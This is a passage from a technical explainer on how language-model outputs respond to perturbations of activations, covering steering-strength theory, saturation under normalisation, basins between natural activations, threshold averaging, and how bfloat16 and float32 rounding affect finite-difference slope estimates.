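On its own, this is a better explanation of the network's insensitivity to steps off the surface than of an exponent above 2. If the surface is flat, a mixture of two directions along it also stays on it, so mapping the activation back to the surface would not suppress the mixture. A mixture can leave a curved surface even when both directions follow it, and mapping the activation back would then delay the plateau edge.

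At least one mixture still had a meaningful effect on the text. When the experimenters rotated Gemma's activations by 30° towards a combination of poverty and femininity, the model continued "The other day I met someone who" with a story about a homeless woman. This makes it less likely that the network removes every mixture as an error, but it is only one example.

### Searching for features by their exponent

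Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim now regard an exponent above 2 as necessary for a feature but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, they searched for the directions that maximise the exponent, which would be a way to find features without labelled examples if a high exponent were a reliable sign of one. The search found directions with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features. They haven't published the details.

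Later results raised doubts about whether it is even necessary. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* reports applying the test to the J-lens, a method from Anthropic that assigns a direction to each token. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturbed layer 36 of the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B along 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words. The single directions were no more sensitive than their mixtures, but contrastive directions were again more sensitive than theirs. English words were harder to test because their directions overlapped so much that only one pair met the usual limit.

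This made Ferreira da Silva trust the J-lens less, since its directions don't seem to match the model's features. But the J-lens otherwise seems to work well, so he also became less confident in the exponent. Without an independent way to identify a language model's features, the experiment can't show which of the two methods is wrong.

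## What happens when the perturbation is large?

Past the plateau edge, the output usually changes quickly and then levels off. If the perturbation is a vector added to the activation, normalisation makes some levelling off inevitable, because when the vector is very long, later layers receive little information except its direction. Language models often stop writing coherent text before the vector gets that long.

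### How normalisation causes saturation

Before each attention step and MLP, a transformer rescales the activation to a standard length. Let N stand for this rescaling. Multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction, so N gives the same result for x + αv as for the same vector divided by α:

N(x + αv) = N(v + x/α).

As α grows, x/α shrinks towards zero and the result approaches N(v). The original activation x gradually disappears from what the next layer reads.

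Suppose x has a norm of 100 and v is a unit vector at right angles to it. The addition then turns the activation by an angle of arctan(α/100):

| α | Angle turned | Part of the rescaled vector along x | Part along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6° | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 84° | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | 89° | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Raising α from 10 to 100 turns the activation by another 39°, but raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 5°.

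The logits saturate too, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves for standard transformers. Later attention steps and MLPs receive rescaled vectors, so their outputs stay bounded however large α becomes. The final activation is therefore αv plus a bounded remainder, and the last normalisation makes that remainder negligible for large α. The logits approach W · N(v), where W is the matrix that converts the final activation into logits. This limit doesn't depend on the prompt. Getting close to it can take a larger α than the table suggests, because αv has to outweigh the outputs of all later layers as well as x.

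Whether the curve saturates depends on the measure. The L2 distance between final activations, measured before the last normalisation, keeps growing almost in proportion to α because αv is still in the residual stream.

The effect of a large perturbation also depends on the path it follows. Rotation at constant norm turns the activation by the same amount at every step, so normalisation can't flatten the curve in this way. When Vardhan and Teja rotated activations in Pythia-410M, the damage still levelled off, so the levelling must have had another cause.

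### A theory of steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* analyses a model simple enough to solve exactly, in order to describe what happens before the limit. The model's vocabulary is divided into separate concepts, such as lowercase and uppercase letters, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context from its own concept, and nothing else about the context affects its probability. The model learns an activation vector h for each context and a matrix W, and computes its logits directly as Wh, with no layers in between. The theory assumes that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data perfectly.

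The steering vector v is the average h over contexts with the target concept minus the average over contexts without it. Adding αv to h adds αWv to the logits. Because the model fits the data perfectly, its logits are the log probabilities of the tokens, up to a constant that softmax ignores. The entry of Wv for token z is therefore, up to such a constant,

M(z) = (average log probability of z with the concept) − (average without it).

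Steering multiplies each token's original probability p(z) by exp(αM(z)) and rescales the results to sum to one. Under the paper's assumptions, M is positive only for tokens of the target concept.

#### Tokens can become more likely and then less likely

The slope of token z's log probability with respect to α is M(z) minus the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. As α increases, probability moves to tokens with a high M, so this average rises. A token becomes more likely while its M is above the average and less likely once the average exceeds it, so only the tokens with the highest M keep becoming more likely.

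An invented example uses three tokens, with M = −1 for "table", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "ecstatic":

| α | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 31.2% | 21.2% | 52.5% |
| 1.5 | 20.9% | 37.3% | 41.8% | 79.1% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 32.8% | 60.5% | 93.3% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 16.5% | 83.0% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 100.0% |

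The probability of "happy" peaks at around α = 1.5, but steering towards joy continues to work beyond that. The combined probability of the two joy words rises in an S-shape, as the theory predicts for any target concept. The paper describes some other concepts as returning to their original probability at extreme strengths, but according to its formula their probability falls to zero.

The simple model has no normalisation, so its logits grow without limit and the tokens with the highest M eventually have all the probability. In a transformer, the logits converge, so tokens with a lower M can keep some of the probability.

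#### The effect on overall performance

For small α, the theory predicts that the cross-entropy (the average loss over the data) increases by

½ α² × (average variance of M),

where the variance weights each token by its probability in a given context. This is the same quadratic start as for KL divergence, so it isn't evidence of a plateau. The paper concludes that steering always harms overall performance. That follows if the model already fits its data perfectly, but an imperfect model could improve slightly with a small step in the right direction.

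#### Tests on real models

The experimenters tested these predictions on eleven language models with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters. They built steering vectors for twelve concepts, such as joy, mathematics and lying, using 500 generated texts with each concept and 500 without it. For each prompt, they plotted the probabilities of the eight tokens most likely at α = 200. Most of these tokens became more likely and then less likely, while a few kept rising. Because the experimenters chose tokens that were likely at a large strength, an initial rise was almost certain, so the later decline is more informative.

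In every model, the cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as the perturbation strength moved away from zero in either direction and levelled off at large strengths, as the theory predicts.

The evidence on concepts is weaker. For each strength, the experimenters sampled 32 completions of each of twelve prompts and asked another language model to judge whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped for middle and late layers but more erratic for early ones. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted, and stricter instructions removed most of it. Under the original instructions, any related word also counted, even in text that made no sense, so a high score doesn't show that the steering still produced usable text.

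### Does steering change the log odds at a constant rate?

Another theory treats steering as a change in how strongly the model believes that a concept applies. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the probability p of an answer that matches the concept as

log(p/(1 − p)) = am + b + γnᵏ.

Here m is the multiplier of the steering vector and n is the number of examples in the prompt. The constant b is the model's initial leaning, a and γ are the strengths of steering and of the examples, and k is less than 1, so each further example adds less. The log odds on the left change linearly with m, so p follows a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that softmax produces for two options. If a = 2, b = −4 and there are no examples, raising m from 0 to 1 increases p from 2% to 12%, and raising it to 2 increases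 p to 50%.

The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say statements that fit a persona, such as someone who believes life has no meaning. They varied the steering strength and gave the model between 0 and 128 example answers. They fitted the equation's four constants at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's behaviour at the others. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour averaged 0.98 over five personas, and was about as high in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. They also used the equation to predict how many examples would make the answer that matched the persona more likely than the alternative, with a correlation of 0.97 in the 8B Llama model.

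These correlations don't show that the equation is right in detail. With many examples in the prompt, the answer almost always matched the persona at every steering strength, and many S-shaped curves would therefore fit that part of the data. Bigelow and colleagues also report that the equation fits averages better than raw responses.

The sigmoid holds only over a limited range. For some personas it broke down beyond a multiplier of about 3, and for others beyond 1.5. At larger strengths, p returned to 0.5, even with many examples. Saturation by normalisation could explain this. If the model's answer no longer depends on the statement, it will match the persona half the time, whichever answer it gives, because "Yes" matches the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half.

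In this account, the log odds change steadily, and only the conversion to probability makes the switch look abrupt. If later layers compress activations into basins, the log odds themselves could stay flat and then jump. Plotting the log odds for individual prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

### A barrier between natural activations

A response curve can also flatten because the perturbed activation has entered a second basin. Finlayson and colleagues studied this by continuing a norm-matched rotation through a full turn, so that the activation moved around a circle centred on the origin. They ran each point on the circle through one or more layers and measured how fast the output moved as the angle θ changed, which they call the speed. A low speed means the layers compress that part of the circle relative to its surroundings.

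They first tried straight lines, but some models' layers added a nearly constant vector to activations with very large norms. The circle avoids this problem. In some experiments they also removed the text before the token, except for a beginning-of-text marker, to reduce the influence of attention.

#### Paths through two activations

The speed was low around natural activations and peaked about 90° away on either side. The researchers compared circles through two natural activations with circles through two synthetic ones. Between natural pairs, the speed rose to a barrier and fell again near the second activation, while synthetic pairs generally had no barrier.

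They tested this on 128 new natural pairs per model, measuring the height of the barrier between the two activations and counting it as zero if both lay in the same basin. Each score below is the chance that a random natural pair has a higher barrier than a random synthetic pair, so guessing would score 0.5. They made the "shuffled" activations by mixing each coordinate's values among natural activations, which preserves the spread of every coordinate but not the relations between coordinates.

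| Synthetic activations | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mean and covariance | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Shuffled coordinates | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

The barrier separates the two kinds of pair well in all three models. The norm stays fixed on the circle, so saturation by normalisation can't explain the second flat region. This region means that the layers also compress activations around the second natural activation.

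The researchers also found that natural activations usually grew moderately in length as they passed through a layer, while synthetic ones shrank at many layers. At the best layer of each model, this change in length distinguished natural activations from synthetic ones with matched covariance with a score between 0.965 and 0.997, but at some early and late layers the score was close to chance.

As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction that moves the activations into more natural regions. Similar growth is only weak evidence for this interpretation, because two activations can grow at the same rate and still be very different. Measuring the distance to the nearest natural activation would test it more directly.

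#### Choosing a steering strength from the basins

If steering works by moving activations between basins, a steering strength that moves them to the middle of the target basin should work better than one that stops short or overshoots. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. Their steering vector was the difference between the average layer-16 activations on Chinese and English Wikipedia text. When they moved activations along this direction, the model's most likely next token was usually English in one basin and Chinese in the next.

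They compared four ways to choose the strength:

- Untuned steering adds the difference between the averages without rescaling it.
- Tuned steering uses one strength for all tokens, chosen on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia to minimise non-Chinese output.
- Adaptive steering moves each activation to the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin.
- Oracle steering tries different strengths on each test activation and keeps the best, which gives an upper limit.

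They tested each method on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web text. The rest of the output was punctuation and other tokens that don't belong to any particular language.

| Measure | Test text | Untuned | Tuned | Adaptive | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token is non-Chinese | Wikipedia | 17.2% | 11.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| | Other web text | 18.7% | 8.2% | 6.6% | 3.9% |
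| Most likely token is Chinese | Wikipedia | 59.2% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| | Other web text | 58.6% | 74.8% | 77.9% | 82.4% |
| Total probability of non-Chinese tokens | Wikipedia | 20.1% | 13.8% | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| | Other web text | 21.5% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 7.7% |
| Total probability of Chinese tokens | Wikipedia | 61.6% | 69.5% | 70.7% | 73.2% |
| | Other web text | 63.8% | 77.6% | 79.5% | 80.3% |

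Adaptive steering beat steering at a fixed, tuned strength on every measure, but most of the improvement over untuned steering came from tuning that single strength. On Wikipedia, where the researchers had tuned the fixed strength, adaptive steering closed only 9% of the gap between tuned steering and the oracle. On other web text, it closed 37% of the gap, reducing the share of non-Chinese tokens by about a fifth.

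The result supports the claim that basins affect behaviour, because the method finds a good strength from the speed of intermediate activations without using the predicted token. However, the comparison doesn't show that finding the basin is necessary, because a simpler rule that also adapts to each activation, such as turning every activation by the same angle, might work as well. The paper calls the method parameter-free, although the method has a set maximum strength and falls back on the tuned strength in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

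The researchers also report separate basins for refusal and compliance in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

### How averaging hides thresholds

A curve averaged over many prompts can look smooth even if the output for each prompt switches abruptly, because the switches happen at different perturbation sizes. The curve then shows the share of prompts whose output has switched by each perturbation size, which is the cumulative distribution of the prompts' thresholds. Its slope measures how closely the thresholds cluster, not how abruptly the output for an individual prompt switches.

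For example, let ten prompts switch at sizes 2.1, 3.3, 3.9, 4.4, 4.8, 5.2, 5.6, 6.1, 6.7 and 7.9. For comparison, let ten other prompts all follow the same sigmoid, with no threshold:

| Perturbation size | Prompt that switches at 4.8 | Mean of ten abrupt switches | Mean of ten identical sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 3 | 0 | 10% | 12% |
| 4 | 0 | 30% | 27% |
| 5 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
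| 6 | 1 | 70% | 73% |
| 7 | 1 | 90% | 88% |
| 8 | 1 | 100% | 95% |

The two means are almost the same, but the individual responses are different. At size 5, half of the abrupt prompts have a response of 0 and half have a response of 1, while every prompt in the other group has a response of 0.5. Plotting the individual curves would show this. An experimenter could also shift each curve so that its steepest point lies at zero before averaging, which would preserve the shape of the jump.

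The sigmoids in steering studies may not describe how a single answer changes with steering strength. Bigelow and colleagues fitted theirs to averages over different questions and sets of examples. These averages could follow a sigmoid because each answer does, or because the answers switch at different strengths.

Text generated from a single prompt can change over a narrow range of perturbation sizes. In one test on GPT-2, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) steered an aggressive continuation towards calm. When the steering strength rose from 0.01 to 0.02, a separate emotion classifier's score for anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041. The strength is a fraction of the activation's norm, but Jeong added a steering vector at all twelve layers, so the total perturbation was larger than either fraction.

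The abrupt change doesn't prove that the activations crossed a plateau edge. GPT-2 always output the most likely next token in this test, so a tiny change in probabilities could change one word and, as a result, the rest of the text. Measuring the logits before the first changed word would avoid this problem.

### Thresholds for individual features

Some steering studies measure a threshold for each direction, though they still average over prompts. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered models along SAE directions associated with refusal. They tried strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 on 100 prompts and recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points.

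| Model and layer | Directions tested | Reached the threshold | Mean strength | Median strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 100 | 88 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 100 | 73 | 3.8 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 75 | 73 | 4.3 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 100 | 54 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 | 300 | 6.1 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 | 300 | 6.7 | 5 |

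The means and medians include only the directions that reached the threshold. The values varied even within one layer. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 23 directions reached the threshold at strength 2, 39 at strength 3 and 25 at strength 5.

These values depend more on the prompts that respond early than on the typical prompt. If each prompt switches once and stays switched, a 10-point rise means a tenth of the prompts have switched. In the ten-prompt example, that happens at size 2.1, which would appear as 3 on this grid of strengths. If every threshold were half as far from 5, it would happen at about 3.5, which would appear as 5. The typical prompt switches at about 5 in both cases.

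Khan and colleagues found that directions with close neighbours in the SAE's dictionary tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was strongest in Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 (−0.55) and much weaker in Llama. They suggest that adding one direction also moves the activation along similar directions, some of which contribute to the same behaviour. In one test on Gemma-2-2B, the closeness of neighbours predicted the required strength better than the change in refusal rate at strength 1 did (rank correlations of −0.44 and −0.34), so the response to a weak perturbation was only a rough guide to the strength a direction would need.

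### When the text stops making sense

Large perturbations can change a behaviour but also damage the text. Khan and colleagues therefore excluded outputs that had fewer than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or had a perplexity above about 148. At layer 20, this removed about 24% of the outputs. Excluding them avoids scoring nonsense, but the average then covers only the prompts that still produce acceptable text, which may differ from the rest.

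At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, so much of the generated text broke down that the researchers left this condition out of their main analysis. They attribute the breakdown to larger activation norms, which they say made the perturbation about 2.5 times as strong as at layer 22 for the same strength settings.

The breakdown of the text can also distort the measured response. Khan and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". At strength 20, this method agreed with an independent judge on only half of the outputs, because repetitive text contained none of the phrases. A keyword-based curve can therefore fall at high strengths because the text has broken down, even if the perturbation still affects the behaviour.

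A large perturbation can degrade generated text without raising its perplexity. When Jeong increased the steering strength from 0.005 to 0.05, perplexity rose 1.7-fold in GPT-2 and 125-fold in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, whose text became incoherent. In Gemma-3-1B, perplexity fell even though the text had degenerated into repeated words, because repetition is easy to predict.

Saturation may help explain the repetition. Adding the same very long vector at every position during text generation pushes the logits at each position toward the same limit. A model that always chooses the most likely token would then keep repeating one token. However, the strengths in these experiments may be too low for that limit to apply.

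### What large effects reveal about ordinary text

Crossing a plateau edge doesn't by itself take an activation outside its normal range. In GPT-2 small, the edge for a random rotation was slightly closer to the original activation than a typical activation from an unrelated text was. Activations from real Chinese text also lie in the basin to which Finlayson and colleagues steered English ones, so the experiments on steering between languages are relevant to ordinary text too. However, a steered activation can match those from Chinese text along the steering direction but differ from them in thousands of other dimensions.

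We learn much less from an effect near the limit set by normalisation. The logits there are close to W · N(v), which we can calculate without running the network on any prompt. If steering towards joy at α = 200 makes "happiness" and "laughter" likely, this may be only because the steering vector aligns with the output directions for those words, so it doesn't show that the layers in between use the vector to represent joy.

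An experimenter can judge whether an effect could occur in ordinary text by measuring how far natural activations extend along the direction d. Suppose their components along d range from −4 to 4, and the activation under study has a component of 1. An edge at α = 2 is then at a component of 3, within the natural range, but an edge at α = 8 is at 9, outside it, so the network may never cross that second edge on ordinary text.

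This check can rule out some effects as unnatural, but it can't establish that the rest are natural. Each component of an activation may be within its usual range even if the combination never occurs on real text, and optimising a vector to change the output may produce such a combination. A stronger check is to find real texts whose activations have the higher component along d and test whether the model's output on them differs in the same way as it does under the perturbation.

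## Can a perturbation be too small to measure?

A perturbation can be too small to measure because computers store numbers with limited precision. Adding a small enough perturbation to an activation can leave the stored value unchanged. A slightly larger one changes the activation, but rounding errors in the later layers can hide its effect on the output. To estimate a slope from small steps, an experimenter therefore needs a step that is large compared with the rounding errors but still stays close to the starting point.

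### How rounding erases a perturbation

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only 128 values between consecutive powers of two. Between 1 and 2, these values are 2⁻⁷ (about 0.0078) apart. The computer rounds each result to the nearest representable value, so increasing an activation of 1 by less than half that gap (about 0.0039) leaves it at 1.

Suppose a perturbation of length 0.1 spreads evenly over an activation with 4,096 components. Each component should change by 0.1/√4,096, or about 0.0016, which is too little to change a component near 1. What happens to other components depends on their size:

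| Size of the component | Gap between neighbouring values | Actual change after adding 0.0016 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| 0.3 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 0.6 | 0.0039 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.0078 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.125 | 0 |

If every component is near 1, the perturbed activation is identical to the original, so the output can't change. If the components differ widely in size, rounding can change the perturbation's direction as well as its length. *Tools for Scientific Computing* (2021) describes the same problem for finite differences, where the computer rounds both the starting point and the shifted point. An experimenter can find the true perturbation by subtracting the stored original from the stored perturbed activation.

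Rounding can also make some directions look more sensitive than others. It erases a perturbation of length 0.1 spread evenly over 4,096 components near 1, but not one of the same length that changes a single such component.

Rounding also discards small changes to a model's weights during training. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that only 0.4–0.5% of Qwen3-1.7B's bfloat16 weights changed in a typical training step, because rounding discarded the other updates.

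However, such rounding can't explain the plateaus in GPT-2 small. The 40° rotation that barely changed its predictions moves the activation by about 38, or typically 1.4 per component. Even the steps of length 0.5 that Giglemiani and colleagues used typically change each component by about 0.018, and bfloat16 can register a change of that size in any component smaller than 8.

### The best step for a finite difference

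Let f(α) be one number from the output, such as a logit, after the activation has moved a distance α along a fixed direction. A central difference estimates the slope at zero from one step of size h in each direction:

[f(h) − f(−h)] / (2h).

NYU's *Forward Difference Formula for the First Derivative* derives the error of this estimate. The Taylor expansions of the two outputs are

f(±h) = f(0) ± h f′(0) + (h²/2) f″(0) ± (h³/6) f‴(0) + …

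Subtracting the expansion of f(−h) from that of f(h) cancels f(0) and the f″ term. Dividing by 2h then leaves the true slope f′(0) plus a truncation error of about (h²/6) f‴(0). If |f‴| is at most M between −h and h, the size of this error is at most Mh²/6.

Rounding adds a second error. If each output is wrong by at most ε, their difference is wrong by at most 2ε, and dividing by 2h turns this into ε/h. The total error is therefore at most

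E(h) = Mh²/6 + ε/h.

A shorter step reduces the first term but increases the second. The bound is smallest where its derivative, Mh/3 − ε/h², is zero, which gives

h = (3ε/M)^(1/3).

At this step the bound equals 3ε/(2h), and two thirds of it comes from rounding.

For a realistic ε, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) measured a typical error of about 0.026 per logit when TinyLlama-1.1B ran with 16-bit numbers. Taking this as ε and assuming M = 1 gives:

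| Step h | Truncation error | Rounding error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 0.43 (best) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.00002 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

If the true slope is 1, a step of 0.01 could give an estimate anywhere from −1.6 to 3.6. The gaps between adjacent numbers are 2¹⁶ times smaller in float32, the usual 32-bit format, than in bfloat16. If ε shrinks by the same factor, the best step becomes about 40 times shorter and the smallest achievable error about 1,600 times smaller.

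Mikulski and Uhl (2026), in *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, measured this trade-off in small networks that solve differential equations. The plot of error against step size was V-shaped in 64-bit, 32-bit and bfloat16 arithmetic. In bfloat16 the best step was about 0.3, comparable to the whole range of inputs, so they judged the format unsuitable for finite differences. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, recommend steps of about 0.001 to 0.01 in float32 and 0.1 in bfloat16 for large language models. Their step sizes don't apply directly to activations because they perturb weights, but bfloat16 probably still needs much larger steps than float32.

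The formula is hard to apply near a plateau edge. If the edge lies within a distance h of the starting point, M can be very large, and the formula gives a much shorter step. In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding may make the estimate at that step useless.

### Three regimes in Llama and GPT-OSS

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied what happens when the step is far too short. They perturbed the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, mostly in float32. For each perturbation of size α in direction d, they measured the change in the final activation before its conversion to logits and divided by the size:

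D(α) = |f(x + αd) − f(x)| / α.

Here f(x) is the whole final activation. In exact arithmetic, D(α) approaches the true slope |Jd| as α shrinks, where J is the Jacobian. Islam and colleagues chose directions with very different true slopes, from 615 to almost zero for one prompt, and found three regimes:

| Regime | Effect on the final activation | Sizes in float32 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | None, down to the last bit | Below a threshold of roughly 10⁻¹⁰ that depends on the input |
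| Chaotic | Rounding errors dominate, so the change is similar in every direction | Just above the threshold |
| Signal-dominated | The change is larger in directions with a larger true slope | Clearly visible at 0.1 |

The threshold of the constant regime averaged 9 × 10⁻¹¹ over 4,096 directions and was only weakly related to the slopes in those directions. Float32 rounding makes this plausible. A perturbation of length 10⁻¹⁰ spread evenly over 4,096 components adds 1.6 × 10⁻¹² to each, which is too small to change components larger than about 0.00003. Whether the perturbation changes anything therefore depends on the smallest components of the embedding, not on the network's slope.

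The paper gives no single perturbation size at which the chaotic regime ends, and there probably isn't one, because the size depends on the direction. The true response is the perturbation size α times the slope along that direction. For the same rounding error, the response therefore exceeds the error at a size about 20 times smaller when the slope is 615 than when it is 31.

In a sweep of tiny steps, the output changed like a staircase, staying flat between sudden jumps. The median change between neighbouring steps was zero, but Llama's mean slope was in the millions because each change was divided by a tiny step size. On one of the two sets of 100 prompts, Llama's final activation never moved more than 0.0001 from its starting value. The jumps are far too small to be the edges of activation plateaus.

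Rounding can still change the predicted token if the top two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues created such a tie for the prompt "The capital of France is" and varied the embedding over a grid, by up to 10⁻⁸ along two directions at a time. The top token differed between about 16% of neighbouring grid points. On ordinary prompts, the top token led by 0.5 to 1 logit on average, so a switch was much less likely. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* similarly found that the top token's lead, not the size of the rounding error, determined whether two number formats produced different text.

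#### What higher precision changes

When Islam and colleagues repeated the measurement in bfloat16, the same regimes appeared at larger perturbation sizes, and in 64-bit arithmetic they appeared at much smaller ones. They conclude that changing the precision moves the regimes but does not remove them. That is true of any finite format, but it also means the constant and chaotic regimes come from the arithmetic, not from the function the network learned.

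Another of their experiments supports this interpretation. Along the direction with a true slope of 615, a single float32 estimate was above 900. They then added random shifts of about 10⁻⁹ to the perturbed and unperturbed inputs and averaged the outputs, so that the rounding errors partly cancelled. With 10 samples the estimate fell to about 600, and it stayed there with 100 or more. The network has an ordinary slope at this point, but rounding error makes an estimate from a single small step inaccurate.

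### A proportional response with a floor

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) found in *Chaos in reason* that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B responds nearly proportionally to small perturbations. They moved one token's embedding by a distance r in float16, which has gaps between adjacent numbers 8 times smaller than bfloat16's, and tracked the size of the disturbance from layer to layer. The disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly constant through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers.

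In the middle layers, the size of the disturbance grew as r to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where r is the size of the perturbation. An exponent of 1 would mean an exactly proportional response, and at 0.993, doubling r multiplies the disturbance by 1.99. The researchers report qualitatively identical results for the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini-instruct. These results are compatible with activation plateaus, where the response can also start as a straight line.

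At very small r, the disturbance stopped shrinking. Jaca and colleagues attribute this floor to float16 rounding because its height is about 0.00049, the gap between neighbouring float16 numbers from 0.5 to 1, where most activation values lie. Rounding is a likely cause, but the match in height is weak evidence for it, because the gap applies to a single component, while the disturbance is the length of a vector with 1,536 components. If rounding affected all of them independently, the floor would be about 0.008. Repeating the measurement in float32 would be a better test, since a floor caused by rounding should drop by a factor of about 8,000.

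The floor also limits the paper's other experiments, which follow the generated text after a perturbation. Jaca and colleagues chose perturbations of 0.00025 to 0.0005 for these experiments, large enough to stand out from rounding but too small to change the first generated token. If a perturbation of 0.00035 were spread evenly over one token's embedding, float16 would round it away in every component larger than about 0.03 in magnitude. The network may therefore have received a different perturbation from the one intended.

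### Do the two papers conflict?

Islam and colleagues report chaos at small perturbation sizes, while Jaca and colleagues report an almost perfectly proportional response. Much of the apparent conflict comes from what they plot. Suppose the true slope is 10 and rounding adds an independent error of length 0.001 to the output:

| Perturbation size | Change in the output | Change divided by size |
|---|---|---|
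| 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 10 |

Jaca and colleagues plot the change in output, which stops shrinking at a floor as the perturbation gets smaller. Islam and colleagues divide that change by the perturbation size, so the same floor appears as a slope that grows without limit as the perturbation shrinks. In both papers, the response to larger perturbations depends on the trained function, and the response to smaller ones depends on rounding.

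The number formats also explain why the transitions occur at such different sizes. Float32 has gaps about 8,000 times smaller than float16, so rounding starts to dominate at much smaller perturbations. The choice of model and layer may also matter. Jaca and colleagues fitted their exponent in the middle layers, whereas Islam and colleagues measured the final activation, and neither group tested the other's models. Running both measurements on one model in both formats would show how much of the difference remains.

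The two papers also use "chaos" differently. Islam and colleagues mean the growth of rounding errors within a single forward pass, while Jaca and colleagues mainly mean the way two generated texts diverge. In about 90% of Jaca and colleagues' pairs, the perturbed and original runs produced the same tokens at first, then differed at one token and quickly separated. The text can change abruptly like this even if the response within each forward pass is proportional to the perturbation, as in Jeong's steering test on GPT-2.

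### Is a flat response learned or caused by rounding?

A response curve can be flat because later layers compress nearby activations or because the computer has rounded the perturbation away. Four checks help to tell these apart:

| Check | If rounding dominates | If the trained function dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat in float32 | The flat range shrinks greatly or disappears | The flat range stays about the same |
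| Halve the step | The estimated slope roughly doubles or changes erratically | The estimated slope settles towards one value |
| Reverse the sign of the step | The two changes in the output aren't opposite | The two changes are nearly opposite |
| Compare with an automatic derivative | The estimates disagree | The estimates agree if the step is short enough |

Switching from bfloat16 to float32 is usually the simplest check. Every bfloat16 number is also a float32 number, so the weights convert exactly and the network still represents the same function. However, the whole forward pass has to run in float32, because storing only the perturbed activation at higher precision doesn't remove the rounding errors in later layers.

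Halving the step works as a check because it cuts the truncation error of a central difference to a quarter but doubles the rounding error. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the rounding error is a line with a slope of −1, as *Roundoff error* shows. Halving the step can be falsely reassuring in the constant regime, where both steps give a derivative estimate of exactly zero. In that case, the experimenter should also try larger steps.

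The sign check is more useful if it compares the directions of the output changes as well as their lengths. A proportional response gives two changes with a cosine similarity near −1. If the outputs of the original run and the two perturbed runs differ only by independent rounding errors of equal size, the similarity is about +0.5, because both changes subtract the same original output.

Automatic differentiation computes a derivative by applying the chain rule to each operation in the network, so it doesn't require subtracting two nearly equal outputs. To choose a step size for finite differences, Mikulski and Uhl try a range of sizes and keep the one whose estimates come closest to the automatic derivative.

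They also warn that a common shortcut for computing many derivatives at once gives wrong values when the inputs interact through self-attention. In a transformer, the automatic derivative and the finite difference must therefore measure the effect of the same change at the same token position. If both give a slope near zero, the function is nearly flat at the starting point. Even an exact derivative, however, can mispredict the effect of a larger change.

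## When does a gradient mispredict the effect of a finite change?

A gradient mispredicts the effect of a finite change when the slope of the response curve differs between the start and end of the change. It misses most of the effect if the change starts on a flat part of the curve and overstates the effect if the curve levels off. In tests from 2026, these errors were typically 4–7% for the outputs of attention heads and above 40% for whole residual-stream activations.

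### The linear estimate and its error

Activation patching replaces an activation a with a + δ and measures the effect, M(a + δ) − M(a), on a number M computed from the output, such as a logit difference. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates this effect as g · δ, where g is the gradient of M at a.

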